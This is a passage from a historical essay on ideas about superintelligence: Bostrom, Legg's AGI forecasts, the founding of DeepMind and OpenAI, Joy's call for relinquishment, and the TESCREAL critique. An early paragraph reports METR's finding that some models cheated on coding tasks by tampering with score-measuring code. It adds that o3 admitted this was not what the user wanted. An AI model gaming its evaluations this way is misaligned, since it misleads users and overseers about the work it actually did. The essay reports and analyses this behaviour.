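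Bostrom had anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that the machine may well understand that paralysed faces aren't what the programmers meant, but that its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what they meant. So showing that models understand people doesn't refute him. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, put the objection in a stronger form, based on the order of events. Bostrom had expected that nobody could install human values in a machine while it was too simple to grasp them, and that once it grasped them it might be powerful enough to resist any change to its goals. But language models came to understand human values fairly well while people could still retrain them, so developers can use that understanding to specify the goal.

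They already do this to some extent. Ough credits Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who both spent time at the institute, with helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer, so nobody has to define a good answer in code.

The method doesn't guarantee that a model will act on what it understands. In June 2025 METR reported that some of the newest models had cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the code that measured their score. When METR's researchers asked o3 whether this was what the user had wanted, it answered no. This resembles, on a small scale, Bostrom's case of a machine that understands what people meant but does something else anyway. His examples with the grins and electrodes now seem dated, but the problem they illustrate remains.

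### A bestseller about recalcitrance

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called the book a "dense meditation" but noted that it had become a New York Times bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, as did Sam Altman, who helped found OpenAI in December 2015. In October 2015 Bostrom spoke about the dangers of future technologies at the United Nations.

AI researchers were more divided. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, took the argument seriously and began researching how to control advanced machines. Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, compared worrying about evil robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

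In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked leading members of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none said within 10 years, 7.5 per cent said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent in more than 25 years and 25 per cent never. Etzioni took this as evidence that experts didn't see a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered that he had asked only about dates. Someone who expects a dangerous machine in 2045 can sensibly want to start preparing now, and Bostrom hadn't claimed that superintelligence was close.

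The institute's funding is clearer evidence of the book's influence than praise is. Between 2006 and 2012, Martin's school gave the institute £1.3 million through an initial grant and its extensions. Sandberg reports that funding rose substantially after the book's success. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the staff grew to about 40. Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up an AI governance programme, which became the institute's largest team.

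### What Bostrom has changed

Bostrom has changed his emphasis more than his argument. In 2024 he published *Deep Utopia*, about how people might find meaning if superintelligence went well and solved their practical problems. Some readers took the book as a sign that he had become more optimistic, but he told Ough that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking. He said the risks had seemed urgent in 2014, and he now wanted to cover another part of the subject.

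His emphasis has changed more on the question of delay. In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that if future generations count, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he counted only people alive now and compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because ageing will kill everyone who waits. He concluded that even a high risk of catastrophe could often be worth accepting, and that in many cases the best plan would be to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. The two papers don't contradict each other, since they count different people, but the second would probably surprise a reader who knew only *Superintelligence*.

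### Who closed the institute?

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds". The Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining contracts. In *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* (2024), Bostrom called the closure "death by bureaucracy". Staff had a joke unit of effort called the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into their account after everyone had approved it. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent.

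The university said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. According to Bostrom, officials told him they lacked the capacity to manage it.

Some of the institute's own people thought it shared the blame. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did it serious harm. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who resigned in 2021, told Bostrom in a letter that he delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg also concedes that the institute didn't put enough effort into university politics.

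Many outsiders suspected another reason for the closure. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email to the Extropians' list, in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it didn't consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom says officials told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure, and Oxford hasn't contradicted him. The hiring freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email can't explain the freeze, but it probably didn't help the institute's relations with the faculty.

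The governance team had already left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new laboratory in the same Faculty of Philosophy for "big-picture thinking" about AI, with entirely different staff.

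## The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind was four years old and newly owned by Google when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, so the book can't have prompted its founding. The company's clearest link with the earlier writers is Shane Legg, one of its three founders. Legg was working as a software engineer when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, he took the forecast he drew from it seriously enough to return to university to study AI.

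### What Legg took from Kurzweil

Legg explained his reasoning to Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 podcast interview. He had accepted Kurzweil's claims that computing power and the world's stock of data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms able to use ever more of both would become very valuable, so people would look hard for them and probably find some. Better algorithms would then make computers and data more valuable and attract more investment. During the 2020s, developers would be able to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and Legg expected this to lead eventually to AGI.

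This describes the training of large language models well, perhaps suspiciously well for a memory more than twenty years old. Legg told Patel that he formed these beliefs around 2001, but in posts from 2009 and 2010 he dated his forecast to about 1999. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) discusses computing power and algorithms at length but doesn't mention growing quantities of data. The posts therefore confirm that he made an early forecast based partly on computing trends, but only his later account supports the part about data.

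In the 2009 post he said he had always been a bit sceptical of Kurzweil's claim that computing power was growing double exponentially. He had begun to see some evidence of such growth but doubted it would last much longer. He also predicted a supercomputer performing 10^18 operations a second by 2020. The first machine officially recognised as reaching that speed came in 2022.

### A name for the goal

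In the late 1990s Legg had worked for Goertzel's AI company, Webmind, in New York. Around 2002 Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for suggestions. Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love the term, but he preferred it to the alternatives and used it for the book and then more widely.

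Kurzweil's term at the time was "strong AI". Goertzel disliked it because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed to belittle programs like Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

Goertzel later learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, when writing about nanotechnology and international security for a conference of Drexler's Foresight Institute. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the brain and can do industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. So two people arrived at the term separately, and both had connections with the futurist circles around the Extropians.

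AGI now has several official definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Legg told Patel that he means a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. A system could meet Legg's definition and still perform worse than the specialists who do most well-paid jobs.

### A thesis on superintelligence

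Legg began his doctorate in Switzerland in 2003, under the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. The thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), is mostly mathematics. It starts from a definition of intelligence that Manning's *Safe Superintelligence* quotes as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg turned this into a score:

intelligence of an agent = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

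V is how well the agent can expect to do in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Simple environments therefore count most, but an agent needs to do well in a huge variety of environments to score close to the maximum.

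Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. The score also depends on the programming language. An environment whose description takes 10 bits in one language and 20 in another gets about a thousand times less weight in the second. Legg told Patel that he never resolved this and now thinks it more natural to compare machines with people.

The mathematics comes largely from Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s, which Hutter had extended to agents that act. Legg still finds it useful. He told Patel that a very good predictor of sequences has already solved much of the problem of general intelligence, and that large language models are roughly such predictors.

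In the last chapter Legg turned to what such machines might do, a subject he called "almost taboo" among researchers. He quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion but stopped just before the proviso that the machine be docile. Chalmers did the same two years later. Legg cited Moravec and Kurzweil on the brain's computing power. He suggested that the Singularity Institute was perhaps the leading organisation working on safe AI, but noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. He listed well-known speakers at the institute's 2007 conference, including Kurzweil and Peter Thiel. The institute's Canadian branch gave the thesis a $10,000 prize.

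This is unusually good evidence of influence, because Legg wrote it before DeepMind existed and named his sources. It doesn't show that he accepted Good's whole argument. In a 2011 interview he said that the builders of a human-level AGI would be more likely than the machine itself to scale it up well beyond human ability. He thought self-improvement after that point might be very fast or impossible.

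### A mean is not a 50 per cent chance

For about ten years Legg predicted that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he replaced this single date with a probability distribution. The most likely year was still 2025, but the mean was 2028 because he thought AGI might well arrive in the 2030s. He put 90 per cent of the probability between 2018 and 2036. On 31 December 2011 he left the prediction unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution, assuming nothing crazy happened, such as a nuclear war.

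A mean can be a long way from the median, which is the 50 per cent point, yet people often retell this forecast as a 50 per cent chance by 2028. Suppose five waiting times are equally likely: 10, 12, 14, 16 and 48 years. The mean is 20 years, but the median is 14, and four of the five waits are shorter than the mean.

A log-normal distribution has the same lopsided shape, with a long tail of late dates. For the waiting time:

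median = (mode × mean × mean)^(1/3)

At the end of 2011, the mode was about 13 years away and the mean about 16. The median was therefore the cube root of 13 × 16 × 16, or 14.9 years, which falls in late 2026. The chance of AGI by 2028 was about 57 per cent on this distribution.

In the 2011 interview, Legg gave a 10 per cent chance by 2018, a 50 per cent chance by 2028 and a 90 per cent chance by 2050. A log-normal curve through those three dates has a mean of about 2032 and is much wider than the other forecast he published that year.

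| When | What Legg said | 50 per cent point |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | mode 2025, mean 2028 | about the end of 2026, if log-normal |
| 2011, interview | 10%, 50% and 90% by 2018, 2028 and 2050 | 2028 |
| 31 December 2011 | log-normal, mode 2025, mean 2028 | late 2026 |
| 2023 | 50% by 2028 | 2028 |
| December 2025 | 50% for "minimal AGI" by 2028 | 2028 |

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes Legg's latest forecast, in which minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI, which covers exceptional work such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. Minimal AGI is close to what Legg meant by AGI in 2023, so he hasn't obviously made the forecast easier to meet since then. What he meant by "roughly human level" in 2009 is less clear.

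The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments on the 2009 post that a 90 per cent range that narrow needs a good explanation of why other well-informed people disagree. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and trends in computing, and that those he had asked mostly shared his view, though he admitted that selection bias was quite likely. Shulman's objection was fair and still stands, because a forecast can turn out to be about right even if its author was too sure of it.

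Legg also made a shorter-term prediction. In December 2011 he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato could play video games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it appeared in 2022, more than two years late, and couldn't process sound.

### A year's preparation for one conversation

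In 2009 Legg was a researcher at University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer who had become a neuroscientist. In a post that December, Legg mentioned that he had recently given a talk on the singularity at the Gatsby Unit, the college's centre for theoretical neuroscience. The two men founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis.

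DeepMind's founders needed an investor who would take AGI seriously. In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes him stalling in his first sentence, just before he said he would be talking about building "AGI". DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis* lists the talk as "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI".

Thiel, who helped pay for the summits, then held a party at his home. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, and talked to him about the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same but have different strengths. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told the New York Times, as quoted by Business Insider (2023). In *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz reports that Yudkowsky introduced them and that Thiel invested £1.4 million of the company's first £2 million.

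Later investors have sometimes been credited with this first round. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, invested only in the second and third rounds, and his fund ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, according to a comment, evidently his own, on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

The summit's influence on DeepMind's funding is therefore well documented, though an investor may also want a profit. The idea of the singularity explains Hassabis's motives less well. He had been interested in games and minds since childhood, and might have started an AI company even if he had never heard of Good or Kurzweil. But he would have struggled to fund a company with no product and an aim that most AI researchers considered cranky. Legg said in 2009 that the AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers for fear of what colleagues would think. Legg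 told Patel that even inside DeepMind, the first person hired to work on safety, in about 2013, agreed to do it only part-time because he was worried about his career.

### Google hires Kurzweil and buys DeepMind

Kurzweil joined Google in December 2012 as a director of engineering. He has said that he asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, for money to start a company based on his latest book, and that Page persuaded him to do the work at Google instead. His team worked on language and contributed to Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails, and to a widely used program for representing the meaning of sentences as numbers.

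The appointment shows that Page took Kurzweil seriously, but Kurzweil does not deserve credit for Google's AI strategy. Other Google researchers developed the transformer to improve machine translation.

Google also won an auction that month that probably mattered more to its work on neural networks. Earlier in 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, had entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. In December they auctioned their tiny company, and Google beat Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind with a bid of $44 million. The three large companies could see the value of image recognition without believing in a singularity.

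Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for between $400 million and $650 million, after DeepMind demonstrated a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen.

### Someone other than Google

In the 2011 interview, Legg had worried that once the mainstream recognized the risks of AI, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. The founders of OpenAI were open about their alarm, but they responded to it by entering the race.

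Elon Musk told CNBC in 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind partly to keep an eye on what was happening in AI. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up funder Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic, and explained the danger much as Bostrom does, without assuming that the machine would be evil. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

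Altman proposed a response to the danger he had described in those posts in emails to Musk, which became public through Musk's later legal fight with OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. In June he proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a first-class requirement. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

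These messages express two different fears. Bostrom's main fear was that nobody would know how to give a superintelligence good goals. If so, an extra competitor makes things worse, because everyone has less time to work out how. Musk and Altman also feared that the wrong people would own the machine, and a second laboratory is an obvious remedy for that. Their sense of the stakes came from Bostrom, but their plan came mostly from their distrust of Google. Bostrom was doubtful about OpenAI's promise to share its work, telling Wired in 2016 that if you had a button that could do bad things to the world, you wouldn't want to give it to everyone.

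OpenAI's leaders had privately accepted part of that criticism within weeks of the launch. In December 2015 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in his essay "Should AI Be Open?" that openness would be dangerous if takeoff was fast. On 2 January 2016 Sutskever, by then OpenAI's research director, sent Musk a summary of the argument and concluded that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing the benefits didn't require sharing the science. Musk answered "Yup". Speculation about takeoff, of the kind that Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued over for years, had affected a decision at OpenAI.

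The emails were written at the time, but each side chose which ones to release in order to win a lawsuit. OpenAI published messages suggesting that Musk had agreed to less openness and wanted control for himself, while Musk's lawyers published messages suggesting that the others had misled him about keeping OpenAI a non-profit. In one message from September 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that they shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and therefore didn't want to give Musk the power to create one either.

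In January 2026 a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, decided that a jury should hear the case, citing entries from Brockman's 2017 diary. Brockman had asked himself what would get him to a billion dollars, and had written that it would be wrong to take the non-profit from Musk and turn it into a company without him. The entries are good evidence of mixed motives two years after the founding. They are much weaker evidence of why anyone started OpenAI in 2015, and they give no reason to think the fear of AI was a pretence.

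In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing, since Yudkowsky had spent years warning against what OpenAI was doing. But his claim about DeepMind fits Metz's account of the party, and his claim about OpenAI at least fits the list of people who read his drafts.

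### Deep learning, money and salaries

A simpler explanation for the founding of both companies is that deep learning had made AI work, and this is partly right about OpenAI. In its launch announcement of December 2015, OpenAI wrote that deep learning had recently produced the best results on a wide variety of problems. The ImageNet result of 2012 had also made Sutskever one of the most sought-after researchers in the world, and the founders' worry about AI would not have produced a laboratory without researchers like him.

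It is much less convincing for DeepMind, which started two years before that result. Legg knew in 2009 that graphics cards could train deep networks about 100 times as fast as ordinary processors, but hardly any investors were interested. He told Patel that ImageNet, which wasn't DeepMind's work, had been very influential in drawing money into the field.

Corporate money explains the laboratories' growth better than their founding. OpenAI started as a non-profit with pledges of $1 billion, of which it says Musk gave less than $45 million. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019, after OpenAI found that its donors couldn't pay for the computing it wanted.

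Competition for staff started immediately. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make massive counter-offers to everyone at OpenAI, and asked whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that OpenAI must hire the best people or DeepMind would beat it, and that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million that year. Yet some researchers turned down better offers to join OpenAI, partly because of its mission. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding team, told Wired that big companies had offered him two or three times his market value, which he found borderline crazy and off-putting.

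### What if nobody had had the visions?

Neural networks would almost certainly have advanced anyway. Google started its Brain project in 2011, and one of its leaders, Andrew Ng, thought worries about superintelligence were premature. Facebook hired the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun in 2013, and he didn't believe in an intelligence explosion either. Most of the ingredients of a modern language model, including the transformer, came from people who were trying to recognise pictures, translate sentences or sell advertising. Legg told Patel he thinks DeepMind may have sped things up a bit, but that other people would have had many of the same ideas before long.

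Without the summit, DeepMind and OpenAI probably wouldn't have existed in anything like their actual form. DeepMind's first funding came through the summit, and OpenAI's founders wanted a rival to Google largely because Google owned DeepMind.

Without these visions, AI development would have differed most in scale and timing. OpenAI spent heavily on ever larger language models before there was an obvious market for them, and such spending is easier to justify if you expect it to lead to AGI. Google had capable chatbots by 2021 but was slow to release them until competition from OpenAI's ChatGPT pushed it to do so in late 2022. Without the visions, similar systems might have reached the public a few years later, and fewer laboratories would have had safety teams when they did. This is a guess, and Legg, who was there, says he finds such questions very hard to reason about.

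If the guess is right, the people who warned most loudly about superintelligence helped to bring it closer. They also made it safer only if the safety teams have done more good than the extra years of slower development would have.

### What companies and legislators mean by the word

By 2025 "superintelligence", a term from the title of Bostrom's book, had become part of company strategy. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". In June his essay "The Gentle Singularity" described the use of AI in AI research as a larval form of recursive self-improvement. In February 2026 he told an audience in Delhi that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them. He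 said that such a system would, for example, run a large company better than any executive and do better research than the best scientists, which is close to what Bostrom meant by the term. His forecast about data centres matches Kurzweil's, but with a much earlier date.

Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, came even closer to Good's idea. In September 2025 he said that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that improves itself and surpasses people.

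Other companies used "superintelligence" to mean something more modest. Meta named its main AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and in July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them reach their goals, make things and be better friends, perhaps through a pair of glasses. This resembles a very capable assistant more than the machine Good described, which was supposed to be the last invention people need ever make. However, Zuckerberg also said that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its systems improving themselves.

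Suleyman, who had left DeepMind and now worked for Microsoft, announced a "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He wanted systems that stay within limits and solve particular problems, and his leading example was medical diagnosis that outperforms doctors. A system that is superhuman only in diagnosis would not meet Good's definition, which requires superiority in every intellectual activity, or Bostrom's, which requires it in almost every domain.

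Some American legislators set a lower threshold of general ability for superintelligence. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to test advanced AI systems for dangers. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people in most areas, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. Under this definition, a machine no better than a person could count as a superintelligence if it could rewrite itself, whereas Legg would call it an AGI.

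## The charge that these visions are religion or ideology

In autumn 1998 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, ran into Kurzweil in a hotel bar after both had spoken at a conference. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle, who said that people couldn't turn into robots because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy was more worried that Kurzweil might be right. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) accepts most of Kurzweil's technical forecast and concludes that people should stop some of the research.

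### Joy's case for giving things up

Until 1999, Joy expected Moore's law to run into physical limits by about 2010. He changed his mind after learning of progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts. He then expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as they were in 2000 (20 doublings, one every 18 months), and thought this would make intelligent robots possible.

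Joy feared robots, nanotechnology and genetic engineering because the products of all three could copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once. Building a nuclear bomb also takes rare materials and a large secret programme, while an engineered plague might take only knowledge and a small laboratory. Joy doubted that defences would help. Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines to hunt down dangerous ones, but Joy thought it could attack the living world, much as an immune system sometimes attacks the body.

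That left what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting some technologies by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to an international ban in 1972. Joy admitted that commercial technologies would be harder to inspect. The precedent is also weaker than he suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for about two decades afterwards.

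Joy was as optimistic as any Extropian about how soon nanotechnology would arrive. He expected molecular electronics to become enormously lucrative by 2010 and thought machines that assemble objects molecule by molecule were likely by about 2020. Neither prediction came true. His worry about engineered diseases has held up better, because laboratories can now order DNA from a supplier.

Kurzweil agreed that the technologies Joy described were feasible. Some scientists had dismissed Joy's essay because they thought these technologies were centuries away, and Kurzweil replied that they were assuming progress would continue at its current pace. But he rejected relinquishment on the scale Joy seemed to want. He argued that giving up nanotechnology would mean giving up much of medicine and manufacturing, because so many industries were working at ever smaller scales. In his view, only something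 like a totalitarian state could enforce such a ban, and the work would pass to the people least likely to obey it. He supported narrower bans, such as a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

Kurzweil's main evidence that defences can work was that people had mostly kept self-copying computer viruses under control. Joy had anticipated this example, pointing out that a runaway program at worst disables a machine or a network. Kurzweil answered that because viruses rarely kill anyone, more people release them and fewer bother with defences. That may be true, but a defence against engineered plagues can't fail many times and still be a success, as a defence against computer viruses can.

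The Extropians were less polite. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published on their institute's website, accused Joy of ignorance and of slighting people who had thought about these questions for years.

Joy also disliked what Kurzweil was hoping for, an objection that would stand even if every forecast in Kurzweil's book came true. Joy borrowed a list of four utopias from the French writer Jacques Attali (eternity, liberty, equality and fraternity) and complained that Kurzweil had chosen eternity rather than fraternity, which Joy preferred.

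### Heaven without a god

People had been joking about "the Rapture for nerds" since a 1998 novel. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, turned the joke into a proper comparison in a 2008 article and a 2010 book, both called *Apocalyptic AI*. He set popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and a few other roboticists and AI researchers beside ancient Jewish and early Christian writings about the end of the world. The main parallels are these:

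| Element | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| a divided world | good powers fight evil ones | minds and machines are held back by biology |
| alienation | the faithful suffer while the wicked rule | people are stuck in bodies that forget, age and die |
| a new world | God replaces the present order | intelligence spreads through the universe |
| new bodies | the dead rise in bodies that don't decay | people copy their minds into machines |
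| a guarantee | God has promised it | evolution and technology are heading there anyway |

The closest parallel between these visions and religion concerns the body. Paul told the Corinthians that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God. In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined a robot surgeon copying a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer, after which the old body dies and the patient wakes in a new machine body.

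Geraci was interested in what such promises do for the people who make them, and didn't present the comparison as an insult. He argued that the promises bring robotics prestige and may help it get money. He also visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, and found that the visions played little part in most researchers' daily work. This fits the rest of the evidence about laboratories before DeepMind.

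The comparison with ancient apocalypses has several weak points. Many of those texts came from people under foreign rule or persecution, whereas Kurzweil was a successful inventor. Geraci answers that people can be alienated from their bodies as well as from a government, but by that standard resentment of ageing is already partly apocalyptic, and so is most of medicine. The ancient texts are also largely about justice, with God separating the righteous from the wicked, and Kurzweil's vision has no equivalent. The comparison also depends on the choice of authors. Moravec and Kurzweil fit the pattern well, but Good's 1965 paper is mostly about neurons, and Vinge found even the best outcome disturbing.

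Finally, Kurzweil gave numbers, so anyone can check his curve against the price of a graphics card, which is not possible with a prophecy of God's kingdom.

Even a perfect resemblance to religion wouldn't show that a forecast is false. Nuclear war resembles Armageddon, but the missiles that could cause it exist. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, nevertheless concludes from the similarities that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

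It seems more useful to ask what believers do when the evidence changes. Kurzweil kept his date of 2045 after replacing the curve it came from with a slower one, which looks like attachment to the date. Yudkowsky dropped his belief that a superintelligence would naturally be good, although it had been the reason for his life's work. He still believed that superintelligence would decide everything, so a critic could call this a change from heaven to hell within the same religion. But he changed his mind because of an argument about goals that other people can check.

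### Seven movements in one acronym

In 2024 the journal *First Monday* published a broader charge by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. They argued that the wish to build AGI grew out of eugenics. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says the acronym TESCREAL began as a convenience, because listing every movement that each person belonged to had made the paper unmanageable. It stands for:

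- **Transhumanism**
- **Extropianism**
- **Singularitarianism**, the belief that a technological singularity is coming, usually with the hope of bringing it about safely
- **Cosmism**, here mainly Goertzel's version, in which uploaded minds and conscious AIs spread into space and re-engineer it
- **Rationalism**, the community around LessWrong that tries to reason better
- **Effective Altruism**, the attempt to use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible
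- **Longtermism**, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) explains how Gebru and Torres connect these movements with eugenics, which they divide into two waves. The first, which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, tried to change a population over generations by controlling who had children. The second arrived with genetic engineering and other technologies that might change people within one generation, and left the decisions to individuals.

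The link from eugenics to transhumanism starts with Julian Huxley. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a guide to the paper, Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, just after he proposed the name "transhumanism". He wanted humanity to transcend itself partly by controlling heredity, so he saw the two projects as connected. He did, however, attack Nazi racial theory in a 1935 book. The evidence for a link to eugenics is good for Huxley but weaker for the movement More and Bell started thirty years later, which took much of its material from cryonics, Drexler and free-market economics.

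A better argument for continuity is that some defenders of enhancement accept the word "eugenics". The philosopher Nicholas Agar called his 2004 defence of parents' choices *Liberal Eugenics*. Selecting embryos for predicted IQ fits that description, whether or not the people involved had read Huxley.

The evidence is strongest for the next link, from transhumanists to believers in the singularity. Globaia credits Mark Plus, an Extropian, with coining the word "singularitarian" in 1991, and messages to the Extropians' list show that Yudkowsky and Bostrom took part in it.

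The last link, to AGI research, is through people and money. Goertzel wrote that he was aiming for "transhuman AGI", and his former employee Legg co-founded DeepMind. Globaia lists more than $1.6 million from Thiel to Yudkowsky's institute, $30 million from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI in 2017, and $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies to Anthropic, out of the $704 million Anthropic raised in its first year or so.

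Each entry in such lists needs checking. The same guide lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under xAI, Musk's AI company, but according to its own note the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. Some of the other sums were investments, and an investor need not share the founders' hopes.

Gebru and Torres also claim that the discriminatory attitudes of the first wave survived. Their evidence includes Extropians ranking races by intelligence in 1996, favorable citations of Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and a scoring system described by Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist. In that system, an IQ had to be above 120 to earn points, and a candidate with an ordinary IQ of 100 lost points.

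One of the paper's arguments does not depend on the history of eugenics. Engineers test a bridge or a translation program against the job it has to do, but a system meant to do everything has no defined job, so nobody can write a complete test for it. Globaia gives the example of Meta's Galactica, which the company advertised for summarising papers and solving mathematics problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Developers can and do test general systems for particular dangers, but passing those tests is little evidence of safety in uses nobody thought of.

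### An email from 1996

The best-known evidence about attitudes on the Extropians' list is an email that Bostrom, then a student in London, wrote in a discussion about offensive ways of communicating. As an example of a blunt statement, he wrote that black people are more stupid than white people, adding that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He then said that most people would take it as an expression of hatred, and used a racial slur to show what they would hear.

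Bostrom published the email himself in January 2023, in *Apology for an Old Email*, after hearing that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material. He repudiated the email and called the slur repulsive. According to Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, he also said he had apologised on the list almost immediately in 1996.

The apology caused nearly as much trouble as the email. Bostrom wrote that he would leave it to others to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability, since it wasn't his field. *Nick Bostrom's “Apology for an Old Email”*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described this as a coded signal and the rest as damage control. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words and said that all people count equally. A commenter on its *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* objected that an organisation can't hold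 beliefs on behalf of a whole community, and that it was unclear whether the statement also condemned the apology. Oxford condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible", as EdCentral reports, and opened the inquiry that later accepted his apology as sincere.

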